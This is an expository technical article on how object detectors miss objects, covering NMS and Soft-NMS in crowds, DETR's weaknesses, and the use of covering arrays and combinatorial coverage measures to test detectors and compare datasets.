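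People who overlap also hide each other, so NMS is not the only cause of this gap. Inaccurate boxes may have kept NMS from deleting some of their detections. If crowded people came in pairs and the detector drew every box perfectly, NMS with a threshold of 0.5 would delete half of their boxes.

A higher NMS threshold keeps more detections of overlapping people but also more duplicates. When Chu and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.6, average precision rose from 85.8 to 88.1. But the miss rate at fixed numbers of false detections per image rose from 42.9% to 45.4%, and it reached 68.5% at a threshold of 0.8.

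### Lowering scores instead of deleting boxes

Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, proposed a gentler rule. Instead of deleting an overlapping box, the detector lowers its score *s*. They tested two formulas:

- linear: new score = *s* × (1 − IoU), for boxes whose IoU reaches the threshold
- Gaussian: new score = *s* × *e*^(−IoU²/σ), for all remaining boxes

With an IoU of 0.6, the linear rule lowers the dark pedestrian's score from 0.55 to 0.22, and the Gaussian rule with σ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.27. Both scores are below the detector's threshold of 0.3, so the detector still misses the pedestrian. A pedestrian with an initial score of 0.78 would drop to 0.31 under the linear rule and narrowly stay in the output.

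Soft-NMS raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN on COCO from 24.4 to 25.5. In Chu and colleagues' tests on CrowdHuman, it raised average precision from 85.8 to 88.2. But at a confidence threshold of 0.7, which gave the best count of people, it found the same 64.9% of overlapping people as ordinary NMS. Average precision also counts correct boxes with low scores, which a detector with a fixed threshold never reports.

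Chu and colleagues changed the detector so that each candidate box predicts up to two people, and NMS cannot use one of these predictions to delete the other. Their detector found 74.6% of the overlapping people in CrowdHuman and 86.1% of the others. In CityPersons, it found 96 of the 108 overlapping people, while the earlier design found 64. Both were trained on the same photographs, so the earlier design had caused many of its misses. More crowd photographs can change the scores and boxes that enter NMS, but not its rule for deleting boxes.

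### What replaces NMS

DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), avoids the rule. It has 100 slots, each of which outputs one box or "no object". In training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one slot so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. All other slots must output "no object", so duplicates raise the loss. Attention layers pass information between slots, which lets the network learn which one should report an object.

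This procedure allows two boxes to overlap heavily. Carion and colleagues found that adding NMS after the first of these layers improved the results by removing duplicates, but adding it after the last layers slightly lowered average precision because it deleted correct boxes.

The original DETR had a different weakness, which was small objects. It matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN overall, with an mAP of 42.0 for both, and beat it on large objects by 61.1 to 53.4, but scored only 20.5 on small objects against 26.6. This is probably partly because its grid is coarse, with one cell for every 32 pixels. Doubling the grid's resolution raised the score on small objects to 22.5 and roughly doubled the computation. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) again measured about 21 on small objects, but for models of the original design.

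The slots also tie position to size again. Carion and colleagues plotted the boxes from 20 of the slots over the whole COCO validation set. Each slot specialised in certain areas of the image and certain box sizes, and nearly all of them could also predict boxes as large as the image. A small object in an unusual place might therefore have few suitable slots, though nobody in these studies tested this. The number of objects of one class was less of a problem, as DETR found all 24 giraffes in an artificial image although no training image contained more than 13.

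This specialisation comes from training, so better data might weaken it, but one-to-one pairing gives the network few positive examples. When Zheng and colleagues increased the training loss for objects near the border, precision in the outermost zone rose from 34.3 to 37.1 for GFocal but only from 47.1 to 47.4 for a DETR-like detector.

Crowds remained difficult for detectors without NMS. *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection* (2020) reports that Deformable DETR did worse than Faster R-CNN on crowded pedestrians, partly because its queries, the starting points for its predictions, were too sparse and too evenly spread. *Selecting Learnable Training Samples is All DETRs Need in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) adds that earlier researchers had found that DETR made more false detections in crowds than convolutional detectors did.

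*Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attributes both duplicates and misses in dense scenes to nearly identical queries. If two slots receive almost the same input, the network has little basis for keeping one slot's detection of a person and suppressing the other's, so it may keep both or suppress both.

Some designers use NMS again in a limited role. *CrowdQuery* (2025) describes a detector that starts with a query at every position on the grid and uses NMS between stages to thin them out. Other DETR variants pair each object with several predictions in extra training branches. According to *MDS-DETR* (2026), applying NMS to the output of those branches often gives better results than the detector's official output. *MDS-DETR* instead trains a separate module to suppress duplicates, and adding NMS to its final output slightly lowered the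 score. The remaining errors come from learned behaviour, so adding crowd photographs to the training set can reduce them, whereas training can't change a fixed overlap rule.

### Two unfamiliar properties at once

In this area, the strongest measurements of combined effects on detectors come from *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They collected photographs of ten kinds of object in which one property differed from the training images, such as the object's shape, pose, texture, surroundings or the weather. To test occlusion, they pasted animals, plants and people over the objects. They also tested images in which two properties were unfamiliar at once.

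Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 40.6 on familiar images. An unfamiliar shape lowered it to 34.9 and an unfamiliar texture to 34.6. If the two losses added up, mAP would be 28.9 when both were unfamiliar. The table compares the observed results with this prediction and with a second one, obtained by multiplying the proportions of mAP that remain after each change alone.

| Unfamiliar properties | Predicted by adding | Predicted by multiplying | Observed mAP |
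|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 28.9 | 29.7 | 10.6 |
| Shape and weather | 22.6 | 24.3 | 9.4 |
| Pose and surroundings | 16.8 | 20.2 | 7.6 |
| Shape and occlusion | 4.3 | 8.6 | 3.7 |

For the first three combinations, mAP is far below both predictions. For shape and occlusion, it is close to the additive prediction, mainly because occlusion alone had already lowered mAP to 10.0, so it could not fall much further. Each row uses different photographs, and those with two unfamiliar properties may also be more extreme in other ways. Even so, the 18-point shortfall for shape and texture is hard to attribute entirely to the choice of images.

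Zhao and colleagues improved Faster R-CNN somewhat by training it on images mixed with other patterns, a method called PixMix. Its mAP rose from 27.0 to 31.3 in unfamiliar surroundings and from 10.0 to 18.5 under occlusion. They did not report whether PixMix also helped with two unfamiliar properties at once.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Zhao and colleagues also compared two backbones, the networks that extract a detector's features. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and Swin-T is a transformer of similar size. Swin-T did somewhat better on familiar images, but both lost about the same amount of accuracy when a property was unfamiliar. The one-stage RetinaNet and the two-stage Faster R-CNN also lost broadly similar amounts, except under occlusion, where RetinaNet kept 38% of its mAP and Faster R-CNN kept 25%.

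Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, did find differences between the two types, but in image classifiers. They rendered 272,000 images of 92 everyday objects in a kitchen, changing the scene step by step. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer, in pairs of nearly equal size and accuracy. For each change, they counted how many of a network's correct answers remained correct, so that a network wasn't penalised for doing worse on rendered images overall.

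ConvNeXt kept more correct answers than Swin when objects turned or the camera looked down from above, and, at most network sizes, when objects shrank. Swin did better when another object hid most of the target. Larger networks and larger training sets made both more robust.

In one of these tests, the camera circled the object, which changed both the viewpoint and the direction of the light. ConvNeXt had a bigger advantage in this test than when only the object turned. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt copes better with lighting. However, an interaction between lighting and viewpoint would produce the same result, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations because the light never changed alone.

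How a network is trained can matter as much as its type. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers on changes of increasing strength and found that ConvNeXt was more robust than a basic vision transformer of similar size but less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training procedure. Comparing an old network of one type with a new one of the other is therefore weak evidence about convolution or attention.

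Results from recent tests of complete detectors also don't divide neatly by type. *Robust Onion* (2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors on images with added noise and found that models with similar backbones were similarly robust even when the rest of the design differed, with 3 exceptions among 23. Large transformer backbones did better than smaller ResNets, so size could account for part of the transformers' advantage.

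*SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors for finding landmines on the ground from drones and ground vehicles. All of them lost accuracy under new conditions. Most YOLO models and RT-DETR lost a lot, while Faster R-CNN and RF-DETR kept a larger share of their original accuracy, even though RF-DETR belongs to the same DETR family as RT-DETR.

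## Choosing test scenes with covering arrays

Researchers found most of the weak combinations described so far because they had decided in advance which properties to study. A tester with a new detector doesn't know whether its weakness is dark clothing at night, small objects near the border or something nobody has tried. Combinatorial testing uses covering arrays to look for such weaknesses without testing an image of every possible scene.

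### A covering array by hand

Four properties with two values each give 16 possible scenes. In the table below, 0 means night, dark clothing, near and fully visible, and 1 means day, bright clothing, far and partly hidden.

| Code | Lighting | Clothing | Distance | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | night | dark | near | fully visible |
| 0111 | night | bright | far | partly hidden |
| 1011 | day | dark | far | partly hidden |
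| 1101 | day | bright | near | partly hidden |
| 1110 | day | bright | far | fully visible |

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are six ways to choose two columns and four pairs of values for each, so these five scenes contain all 24 pairs. A covering array of strength *t* contains every valid *t*-way combination in at least one row, so this table is a covering array of strength 2.

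Five scenes are enough because each one contains six pairs. Four scenes would have room for exactly 24 pairs with no repeats, which is possible for three two-valued properties but not for four. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the general rule for two-valued properties without constraints. The minimum number of tests is the smallest *N* for which

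number of properties ≤ C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. The right-hand side is 4 for *N* = 5, 10 for *N* = 6 and 35 for *N* = 8. Testing ten properties therefore takes only 6 of the 1,024 possible scenes.

The five scenes contain only 20 of the 32 triples. For example, no scene has 0, 0, 1 in the first three columns, which is a distant pedestrian in dark clothing at night. The scenes do include each pair from that triple (night with dark clothing in the first, night with far in the second, and dark clothing with far in the third), but a detector that fails only when all three values occur together would pass every test. Covering all 32 triples takes eight scenes, one for each combination of the first three properties, with the fourth property set to 1 when an odd number of the others are 1 and to 0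 otherwise.

### Input models and constraints

A tester first writes an input model, which lists the properties, their values and the constraints between them. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a covering array relative to such a model, so the array needs to cover only the combinations that the constraints allow. In the paper's example from ordinary software, one constraint leaves 34 of 36 configurations valid, and 9 tests cover every valid pair of values. The array guarantees coverage only for properties in the model, so if nobody lists clothing colour, the colours in the test scenes are left to chance.

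Constraints exclude impossible scenes, such as sun glare at night. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, in *Constraint Handling In Combinatorial Test Generation Using Forbidden Tuples*, distinguish two general ways of handling constraints. One uses a list of forbidden combinations, and the other uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical rules.

Deleting impossible rows after generating an array does not work, because a deleted row may have been the only one containing some valid pair. *Combinatorial Testing with Constraints for Negative Test Cases* (Fögen and Lichter, 2018) points out that in ordinary software, a test that violates a constraint cannot run or stops early, so its other values remain untested. Constraints that are too strict are also risky, because a tester who forbids a scene that seems unlikely removes the kind of rare combination that the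 method is good at including.

### Building an array with IPOG

Testers rarely build arrays by hand. A widely used algorithm is IPOG, which Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, published in 2007. It starts with all combinations of the first *t* properties and then adds the other properties one at a time, in two steps:

- Horizontal growth gives every existing row a value for the new property, each time choosing the value that covers the most combinations still missing.
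- Vertical growth adds rows for whatever is still missing.

The example starts with three properties: lighting (day or night), clothing (bright or dark) and distance (near, middle or far). They have the same numbers of values as the properties in an example from the slides *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*. To cover every pair of values from different properties, IPOG starts with the four combinations of lighting and clothing.

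Adding distance creates 12 new pairs, six with lighting and six with clothing. The first row, "day, bright", gets "near". For the second row, "day, dark", "near" would add only one new pair, because "day, near" is already covered. "Middle" would add two, so the algorithm assigns it. In the same way, "night, bright" gets "far" and "night, dark" gets "near". That leaves four pairs, "day, far", "night, middle", "bright, middle" and "dark, far". Two new rows, "night, bright, middle" and "day, dark, far", cover them all.

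The fourth property is sun glare, with the constraint that there is no glare at night. Whenever the algorithm considers a value, it has to check that the row can still become a valid scene, so the three night rows can only get "no". Of the day rows, the first gets "no" and the other two get "yes". Two pairs are still missing, "bright, glare" and "near, glare". Vertical growth adds a row for "bright, glare" and leaves its other cells open. It then sets that row's distance to "near" to cover the last pair, and the constraint forces the lighting to "day".

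| Lighting | Clothing | Distance | Sun glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | bright | near | no |
| day | dark | middle | yes |
| night | bright | far | no |
| night | dark | near | no |
| night | bright | middle | no |
| day | dark | far | yes |
| day | bright | near | yes |

These seven scenes, out of 18 valid ones, contain every valid pair. Six scenes would be enough without the constraint, but not with it. Each distance needs a scene with glare, which must be by day, and a night scene, which must be without glare. Those two scenes at each of the three distances already make six, so "day, no glare" would never appear. A constraint can therefore increase the number of tests even though it removes scenes. Serra and colleagues note that forbidden pairs also make finding the smallest array NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large model.

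An algorithm that checks each constraint separately as it adds values can produce a row that it cannot complete. For example, if the rules require a wet road in rain and a dry road in a tunnel, a row with "rain" and "tunnel" breaks neither rule until the algorithm reaches the road surface, where no value is allowed. *High-level Constraint Support For Combinatorial Testing* calls this a "future conflict". IPOG-C, a version of the algorithm that handles constraints, avoids it by using a solver to check whether the unfinished row has any valid completion. Kacker (2013), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Constraint Handling in Combinatorial Test Generation*, reports that three optimisations made this 10 to 100 times faster for most of the systems tested. The free tool ACTS includes the algorithm.

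IPOG works for any input model, but it does not always find the smallest array. In an example by Lei and colleagues, three properties have two values and a fourth has three. IPOG builds a 3-way array with 14 of the 24 possible tests, although 12 would be enough. The number of tests grows roughly with *d*ᵗ × log *n*, where *d* is the largest number of values, *t* the strength and *n* the number of properties. It therefore grows much more slowly with added properties than with finer values or higher strengths. For 20 properties with ten values each, 180 of the 10²⁰ possible scenes can cover all pairs of values.

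### A street crossing with ten properties

*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to camera images for automated driving. In its scenario, a child crosses the road in front of a car at a junction with traffic lights. Seven properties describe the surroundings: time of day, haze or fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections on the road and shadows on the road. Three describe the person: adult or child, pose, and contrast with the background.

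These properties allow 11,520 scenes. One constraint, that a wet or icy street always has reflections, reduces the number to 9,216. PICT, another free generator, produced the following arrays in at most 11 seconds each.

| Strength *t* | Valid combinations | Test scenes | Share of all valid scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 | 5.9% |
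| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 | 13% |
| 7 | 84,112 | 2,484 | 27% |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 | 48% |

The pairwise array is almost as small as possible. Street condition has five values and time of day has four, so those two properties alone require 20 scenes.

Gladisch and colleagues compared the array with random sets of scenes, drawing 100 sets of each size. On average, sets of 21 scenes, the same size as the array, covered more than 90% of the pairs and missed about 28. Sets of 50 missed about 3, and sets of 100 usually missed none, so random selection needs several times as many scenes as the array to cover the last few pairs. The missed pairs come mostly from properties with many values. A particular street condition at a particular time of day has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in each random scene, so the chance that it is absent from all 21 is 0.95²¹, or 34%. For a pair from two properties with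 two values each, the chance is only 0.2%.

Random scenes in this comparison had an advantage over ordinary data collection because every value was equally likely. If two values each occur in 5% of photographs and are independent, it takes about 1,200 photographs to have a 95% chance that at least one contains both.

### Reusing earlier tests

Testers usually have some scenes already. Gladisch and colleagues had eight for the street crossing, which contained 175 of the 321 pairs. Starting from these, PICT added 15 more. The total was 23 scenes, compared with 21 for an array built from scratch, but the team had to produce only the 15 new ones.

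A larger model of roads and lanes, with 15 properties and 1.8 trillion possible configurations, needed 420 tests. The team then added road friction, with four values. A new array would still have 420 tests, because varying friction across the existing rows could cover the extra pairs. But all the old tests had normal friction, so keeping them meant adding 63 more. When the team assigned friction values to the old tests at random, nine of ten trials needed no extra test and the tenth needed one. Varying properties that are not yet in the model, and recording their values, can therefore save work later.

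### Pairs of labels in two driving data sets

The same tool can show which pairs an existing data set contains. Cityscapes and A2D2 are collections of street photographs in which annotators marked the pixels of each object and surface. Detailed descriptions of the scenes were not available, so Gladisch and colleagues turned each class label into a property with two values, present and absent. A label counted as present if it covered at least 50 pixels.

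| Data set | Images | Labels | Possible pairs | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Much of the gap in Cityscapes has little to do with traffic. Three labels (the camera car itself, licence plates and areas outside the region of interest) are each either present in every image or absent from every image. They account for about 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs in the training set, and without them coverage would be about 98%. The validation set also has a more meaningful gap, which is that it contains no tunnels.

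These percentages depend only on which labels are present in each image. An image with a person and a bus covers the pair "person, bus" whether the person is in front of the bus or 50 metres away, and at any time of day. The pair "no person, no bus" counts just as much. PICT needed only 13 tests to cover all the Cityscapes pairs (Serra and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 8), so 89.8% from 2,307 photographs is not impressive. Gladisch and colleagues also measured only coverage and did not run a detector on the scenes, so their results do not show that an array finds more misses than random scenes do.

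### How many properties a failure involves

The choice of *t* depends on how many properties must combine to cause a failure. In ordinary software the number is small. Qin and colleagues report that, in analyses of fault reports from several projects, tests of all pairs could detect over 70% of faults and tests of all triples about 90%. In a similar study, 6-way tests could detect nearly all faults. NIST concludes that nearly all failures involve at most six factors, so testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations can provide high assurance.

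The finding makes sense for software written as explicit rules. A condition such as "if the network is down and the cache is empty" rarely mentions more than a few variables, and the faulty code runs whenever those variables satisfy the condition. A neural network has no such conditions. Instead, many scene properties can each change a class score slightly, and the detector misses the object when their combined effect pushes the score below the threshold.

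Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.80 under easy conditions, the detection threshold is 0.3, and each of ten properties has an easy value and a hard one that lowers the score by 0.06. The detector still finds the pedestrian with eight hard values, when the score is 0.32, but misses the pedestrian with nine, when it is 0.26. Only 11 of the 1,024 scenes cause a miss, and a 6-way array may contain none of them. But in the earlier example of class scores, night and dark clothing together are enough to cause a miss, and a pairwise array will include that pair.

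Experiments have not settled which of these cases is typical. Faster R-CNN mistook the black sports car for a boat because of the car's colour and degree of occlusion, but the lake beside it may also have been necessary. Studies that vary only two properties cannot rule out failures that require more. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) states that the upper limit on the number of factors involved in a failure is still unknown for driving systems. Testers of detectors have good reason to start with pairs and triples, which need fewer scenes than larger combinations, but they cannot rely on six-way tests as software testers can.

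### Why each combination needs several images

A covering array guarantees that a combination appears, which for ordinary software is often enough, since the same input usually gives the same result. A detector may miss a distant pedestrian in dark clothing in one image and find a different one, in the same conditions, in the next. If a combination fails a share *p* of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent images is:

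chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 30%, it takes nine images to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. It takes 29 images at a failure rate of 10% and 59 at 5%.

One miss in nine images is still weak evidence of a bad combination. A detector that misses 4% of pedestrians under all conditions has a 31% chance of at least one miss in nine images. Flagging a combination only after three misses reduces the false alarm rate to less than 0.5%, but the test then detects a combination with a 30% failure rate only 54% of the time. Improving both rates requires more images.

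The images must also be independent. Nine successive frames of a video show the same pedestrian on the same street, and the detector will often get all of them right or all wrong. The person, the street and everything else outside the input model should vary between images.

A covering array repeats some pairs. Each scene in the street-crossing model contains 45 pairs, so 21 scenes contain each of the 321 pairs about three times on average. Pairs from properties with two values occur about five times, while most pairs of street condition and time of day occur once. A tester can make nine images of each scene, 189 in total, or generate nine different arrays and make one image of each scene, for the same total. Repeating the scenes shows which complete scenes fail consistently, while using different arrays combines each pair with more varied values of the other properties and covers more triples.

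### From a row to an image with a known answer

A row such as "night, dark, near, fully visible" only describes a scene, so the tester has to turn it into an image and know the correct bounding boxes.

The easiest way to produce a test scene is to alter an existing photograph. A program can darken, blur or rotate it, but cannot easily turn a pedestrian around or move the sun. The existing bounding boxes remain correct if every object stays in place and recognisable. If the program rotates or shifts the picture, it must move the boxes to match.

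A simulator can set every property in the model and calculate exact bounding boxes from the objects' positions, but its images may differ from camera images in ways that affect the detector. Generative models, such as those used to make the BEV2EGO scenes, produce more realistic textures, but their images may not match the description.

Gladisch and colleagues also suggest giving the array's rows to the people who collect data. Annotators must then draw the bounding boxes, and a driver may take a long time to find a scene that matches ten specified values. Adding existing photographs to the array first, as with the eight earlier scenes, leaves fewer new scenes to find.

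When the correct answer is unknown, testers sometimes compare several networks and treat disagreement as an error. This method misses mistakes that all the networks make, and it doesn't identify which network is wrong when they disagree.

### Combining harmless changes to a photograph

*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) tested three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. The team chose 19 photographs with different steering angles and seven kinds of image change, including blur, brightness, contrast and rotation, each with ten settings. This design could also be adapted to object detectors.

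They first tried all 70 settings one at a time on each photograph and kept those that changed each network's answer by no more than 2.5°, which left 16 to 50 settings per photograph. They then used ACTS to build pairwise arrays from these settings, which gave 33 to 126 altered images per photograph and 2,046 in total.

Many images still changed the answer by more than 2.5°. In one set of 121 images, this happened 29 times with the network Autumn and 95 times with Chauffeur. The third network, Rambo, was much more stable, and its answer never changed by that much for 8 of the 19 photographs.

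The team had removed every setting that was harmful alone, so these errors required a combination of changes. The changes need not have interacted, because their separate effects could add up. Each image had up to seven changes, and if each moved the steering angle by 2° in the same direction, the total would be 14°. For the same reason, an error on one image does not show that a pair of changes caused it.

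The team also compared the three networks with one another, in case the changes had altered the correct angle. The networks' answers differed by more than 2.5° in 85% of the images and by more than 7.5° in 32%. The 2.5° threshold is too strict to be informative, because the answers for one of the photographs already differed by about 5.3° before any change.

*Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a follow-up by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, found that pairwise images activated more of the networks' neurons than images from an earlier tool did. NIST considers it far from clear that such neuron coverage is related to safety. A comparison with random testing would be more useful, but the team left that to future work.

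### Covering the range of a generative model

Writing an input model by hand takes time, and people may leave out important properties. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) instead finds properties with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each training image into a short list of numbers and to turn such a list back into an image. In the paper's tests, the lists had 8 to 30 numbers, each roughly following a bell curve centered on zero.

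The method divides the range of each number into 20 equally probable intervals and builds a covering array from them. It then picks a point within each row's intervals and turns it into an image. With 20 intervals per number, covering all triples takes at least 8,000 images, and the arrays had between 13,500 and 29,700.

A constraint can restrict the array to rare images. Points far from zero correspond to unusual images, so the method accepts only rows that can produce a point at a given distance from zero. The table compares arrays for the most ordinary 99% of the distribution with arrays for a thin outer shell containing about 0.01%. For each type of image, the team trained two networks and counted how often they disagreed.

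| Type of image | Disagreement, ordinary images | Disagreement, rare images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion items | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runways | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The networks disagreed more often on rare images in four of the five cases. This fits the idea that networks fail more on unusual combinations, but some of the generated images may be unclear. A digit that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9, for example, has no correct label. On real test photographs of fashion items, the two networks had error rates of 6.4% and 7.7%, so they can have disagreed on at most 14% of them. They disagreed on 24% of the generated "ordinary" images. Dola and colleagues measured how realistic the ordinary images were, but not the rare ones.

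Random sampling needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many images as the covering arrays to cover all triples in the ordinary range. For the rare shell, an hour of random sampling produced between 543 million and 1.7 billion points, nearly all of them outside the shell, and still covered only 85% to 97% of the triples. The covering arrays took at most eight minutes. The comparison measured only coverage and time, so it does not show that an image from the array is more likely to cause an error than a random image from the same shell.

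The networks in this study classify pictures or predict angles, and using the method for detectors would require a generator that also provides bounding boxes. The numbers also have no names. A tester who learns that the fourth number in interval 3 and the ninth in interval 17 together cause errors still has to work out from the images what they have in common before anyone can collect more photographs like them.

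### Combinatorial, search-based and random tests

A covering array is fixed before the first test runs, whereas search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. A genetic algorithm, for example, starts with random scenes, keeps those that came closest to a failure, and mixes and alters their values to make new scenes.

Klück and colleagues compared both methods with random testing on two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system. Each prototype contained a module that detects objects ahead and a function that controls the brakes. The scenes ran in a simulator and followed the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. Each scene had one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. The search favoured scenes in which little time was left before a collision. All three methods used the same input model and similar numbers of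 tests.

The combinatorial tests of strength 3 found every type of fault listed in the study. Search-based and random tests also found faults, but not every type in every experiment. Combinatorial tests also had the highest coverage of combinations, as expected of a method designed to maximise it.

This is the most direct evidence that covering arrays help find failures in a driving system, but it comes from two prototypes of one function. It also concerns crashes rather than missed detections. A car may brake in time even if the detector misses a pedestrian in several frames, and it may crash because of a brake control fault even if every bounding box was correct.

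Results from other software support the same conclusion. Klück and colleagues cite a comparison in which combinatorial testing detected failures better than random testing in 98% of 1,683 test scenarios with known constraints. The advantage of search-based testing is less certain. Sorokin (2024) found that NSGA-II, a common genetic algorithm, did not outperform random testing in covering the inputs that reveal failures, even when modified to produce more diverse tests. A search tends to stay near a failure it has found, which is efficient for finding a single crash but not for finding all the different kinds.

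Klück and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. They suggest search-based tests for finding failures quickly during development and combinatorial tests for the final assessment, while random tests may be enough for an immature system that fails often. The methods can also be combined, with an array covering each combination of coarse values such as "far" and "partly hidden", and a search then varying the exact distance and occlusion within the combinations that came closest to causing a failure.

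## Measuring which combinations a data set contains

A covering array determines in advance which combinations the test scenes will contain. Most training and test images are collected without anyone planning their combinations, often by cars driving around with a camera. A developer can count the combinations afterwards, using an input model and a table that lists every property's value for each image. For a detector, the table works better with one row per object than one per image, because two pedestrians in the same image can differ in distance and clothing.

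### Coverage of one data set and difference between two

Combinatorial coverage is the share of valid *t*-way combinations that appear in a data set. If *D*ᵗ is the set of *t*-way combinations in data set *D*, and *U*ᵗ is the set of all valid ones, then:

coverage(*D*) = |*D*ᵗ| / |*U*ᵗ|

The bars stand for the number of combinations in a set. Each combination counts once, whether one image contains it or a thousand do.

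Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for comparing two data sets, set difference coverage. It is the share of the combinations in data set *A* that are missing from data set *B*:

set difference coverage(*A*, *B*) = |*A*ᵗ \ *B*ᵗ| / |*A*ᵗ|

The backslash means "without". Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage. The value is 0 when *B* contains every combination in *A*, and 1 when it contains none of them.

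The table shows an invented training set of four images and a test set of three. Each image contains one pedestrian. Distance can be near, middle or far, and each of the other properties has two possible values.

| Image | Lighting | Clothing | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | day | bright | near |
| Training 2 | day | dark | near |
| Training 3 | night | bright | middle |
| Training 4 | day | bright | far |
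| Test 1 | day | bright | near |
| Test 2 | day | dark | near |
| Test 3 | night | dark | far |

These properties allow 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 pairs of values. The training set contains three pairs of lighting and clothing, three of lighting and distance, and four of clothing and distance, so its pairwise coverage is 10/16, or 62.5%. The test set contains eight of the 16 pairs, so its coverage is 50%.

Three of the eight test pairs never occur in training: "night, dark", "night, far" and "dark, far". The set difference coverage of the test set relative to the training set is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%. All three pairs come from the last test image. Night, dark clothing and a distant pedestrian each occur in training, so a developer who checked single values would have found nothing missing.

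In the other direction, five of the ten training pairs never occur in the test set, which gives 50%. The 37.5% indicates risk, because the detector will meet those pairs without having trained on them. The 50% measures how thorough the test is, since half of the training pairs go unchecked. According to the documentation of *CODEX*, a coverage tool from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute, the two directions are enough to tell whether the sets contain the same combinations, overlap partly or share none, or whether one contains the other.

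Set difference coverage doesn't require the number of valid combinations, which is often uncertain. That number also lowered the coverage of Cityscapes, where some labels never vary.

A single percentage can hide the absence of many combinations of two particular properties. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) therefore also reports the lowest coverage of any set of *t* properties. In the toy training set, the lowest is 50%, for lighting and distance. Coverage tends to fall quickly as *t* rises. The paper cites tests that engineers at the train manufacturer Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand. On average, these tests contained 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations.

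The object's class can be one of the properties, and for detectors it probably should be. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) mention a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because its training images lacked huskies in snow. Counting backgrounds alone would not have revealed this gap, because the images included plenty of snow and only the pair "husky, snow" was missing.

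### Aircraft in northern and southern California

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues illustrated their measure with two sets of satellite images from California, 21,151 from the south and 10,849 from the north. Kuhn (2023) gives the details in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*. Each model was a classifier that decided whether an image contained an aeroplane, and drew no boxes. The model trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones, while the model trained on the smaller northern set lost none on the southern images.

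The researchers described each image by 12 features and divided the range of each feature into three equal parts. The northern images contained 93% of all possible pairs of these parts from different features, and the southern images contained 83%. Of the pairs in the northern set, 12% were missing from the southern set, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. These figures imply that, of every 100 possible pairs, about 82 appeared in both sets, 11 appeared only in the northern set, and one or two appeared only in the southern set. So the southern set's extra images mostly repeated pairs that the northern set also had. Many pairs in the northern images were therefore new to the southern model, while very few in the southern images were new to the northern model.

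This fits the idea that missing combinations caused the loss, but it is a single comparison. Even a measure unrelated to accuracy would have had an even chance of predicting the direction of the difference. The northern images may also be harder. A model trained on hard images could do well on easy ones, while one trained on easy images could do poorly on hard ones, and a harder set might well be more varied. One could distinguish these explanations by comparing the southern model's accuracy on northern images that contain a missing pair with its accuracy on those that don't. Kuhn writes that much more work is needed to understand how such differences relate to accuracy.

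### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, made that kind of comparison on a simpler task, the classification of handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six angles from 15° to 90°. Four properties described every image:

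- the digit, from 0 to 9
- whether the digit has a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do
- the density of the image, which is its average pixel value in four bins
- a learned property with 25 values, called the region

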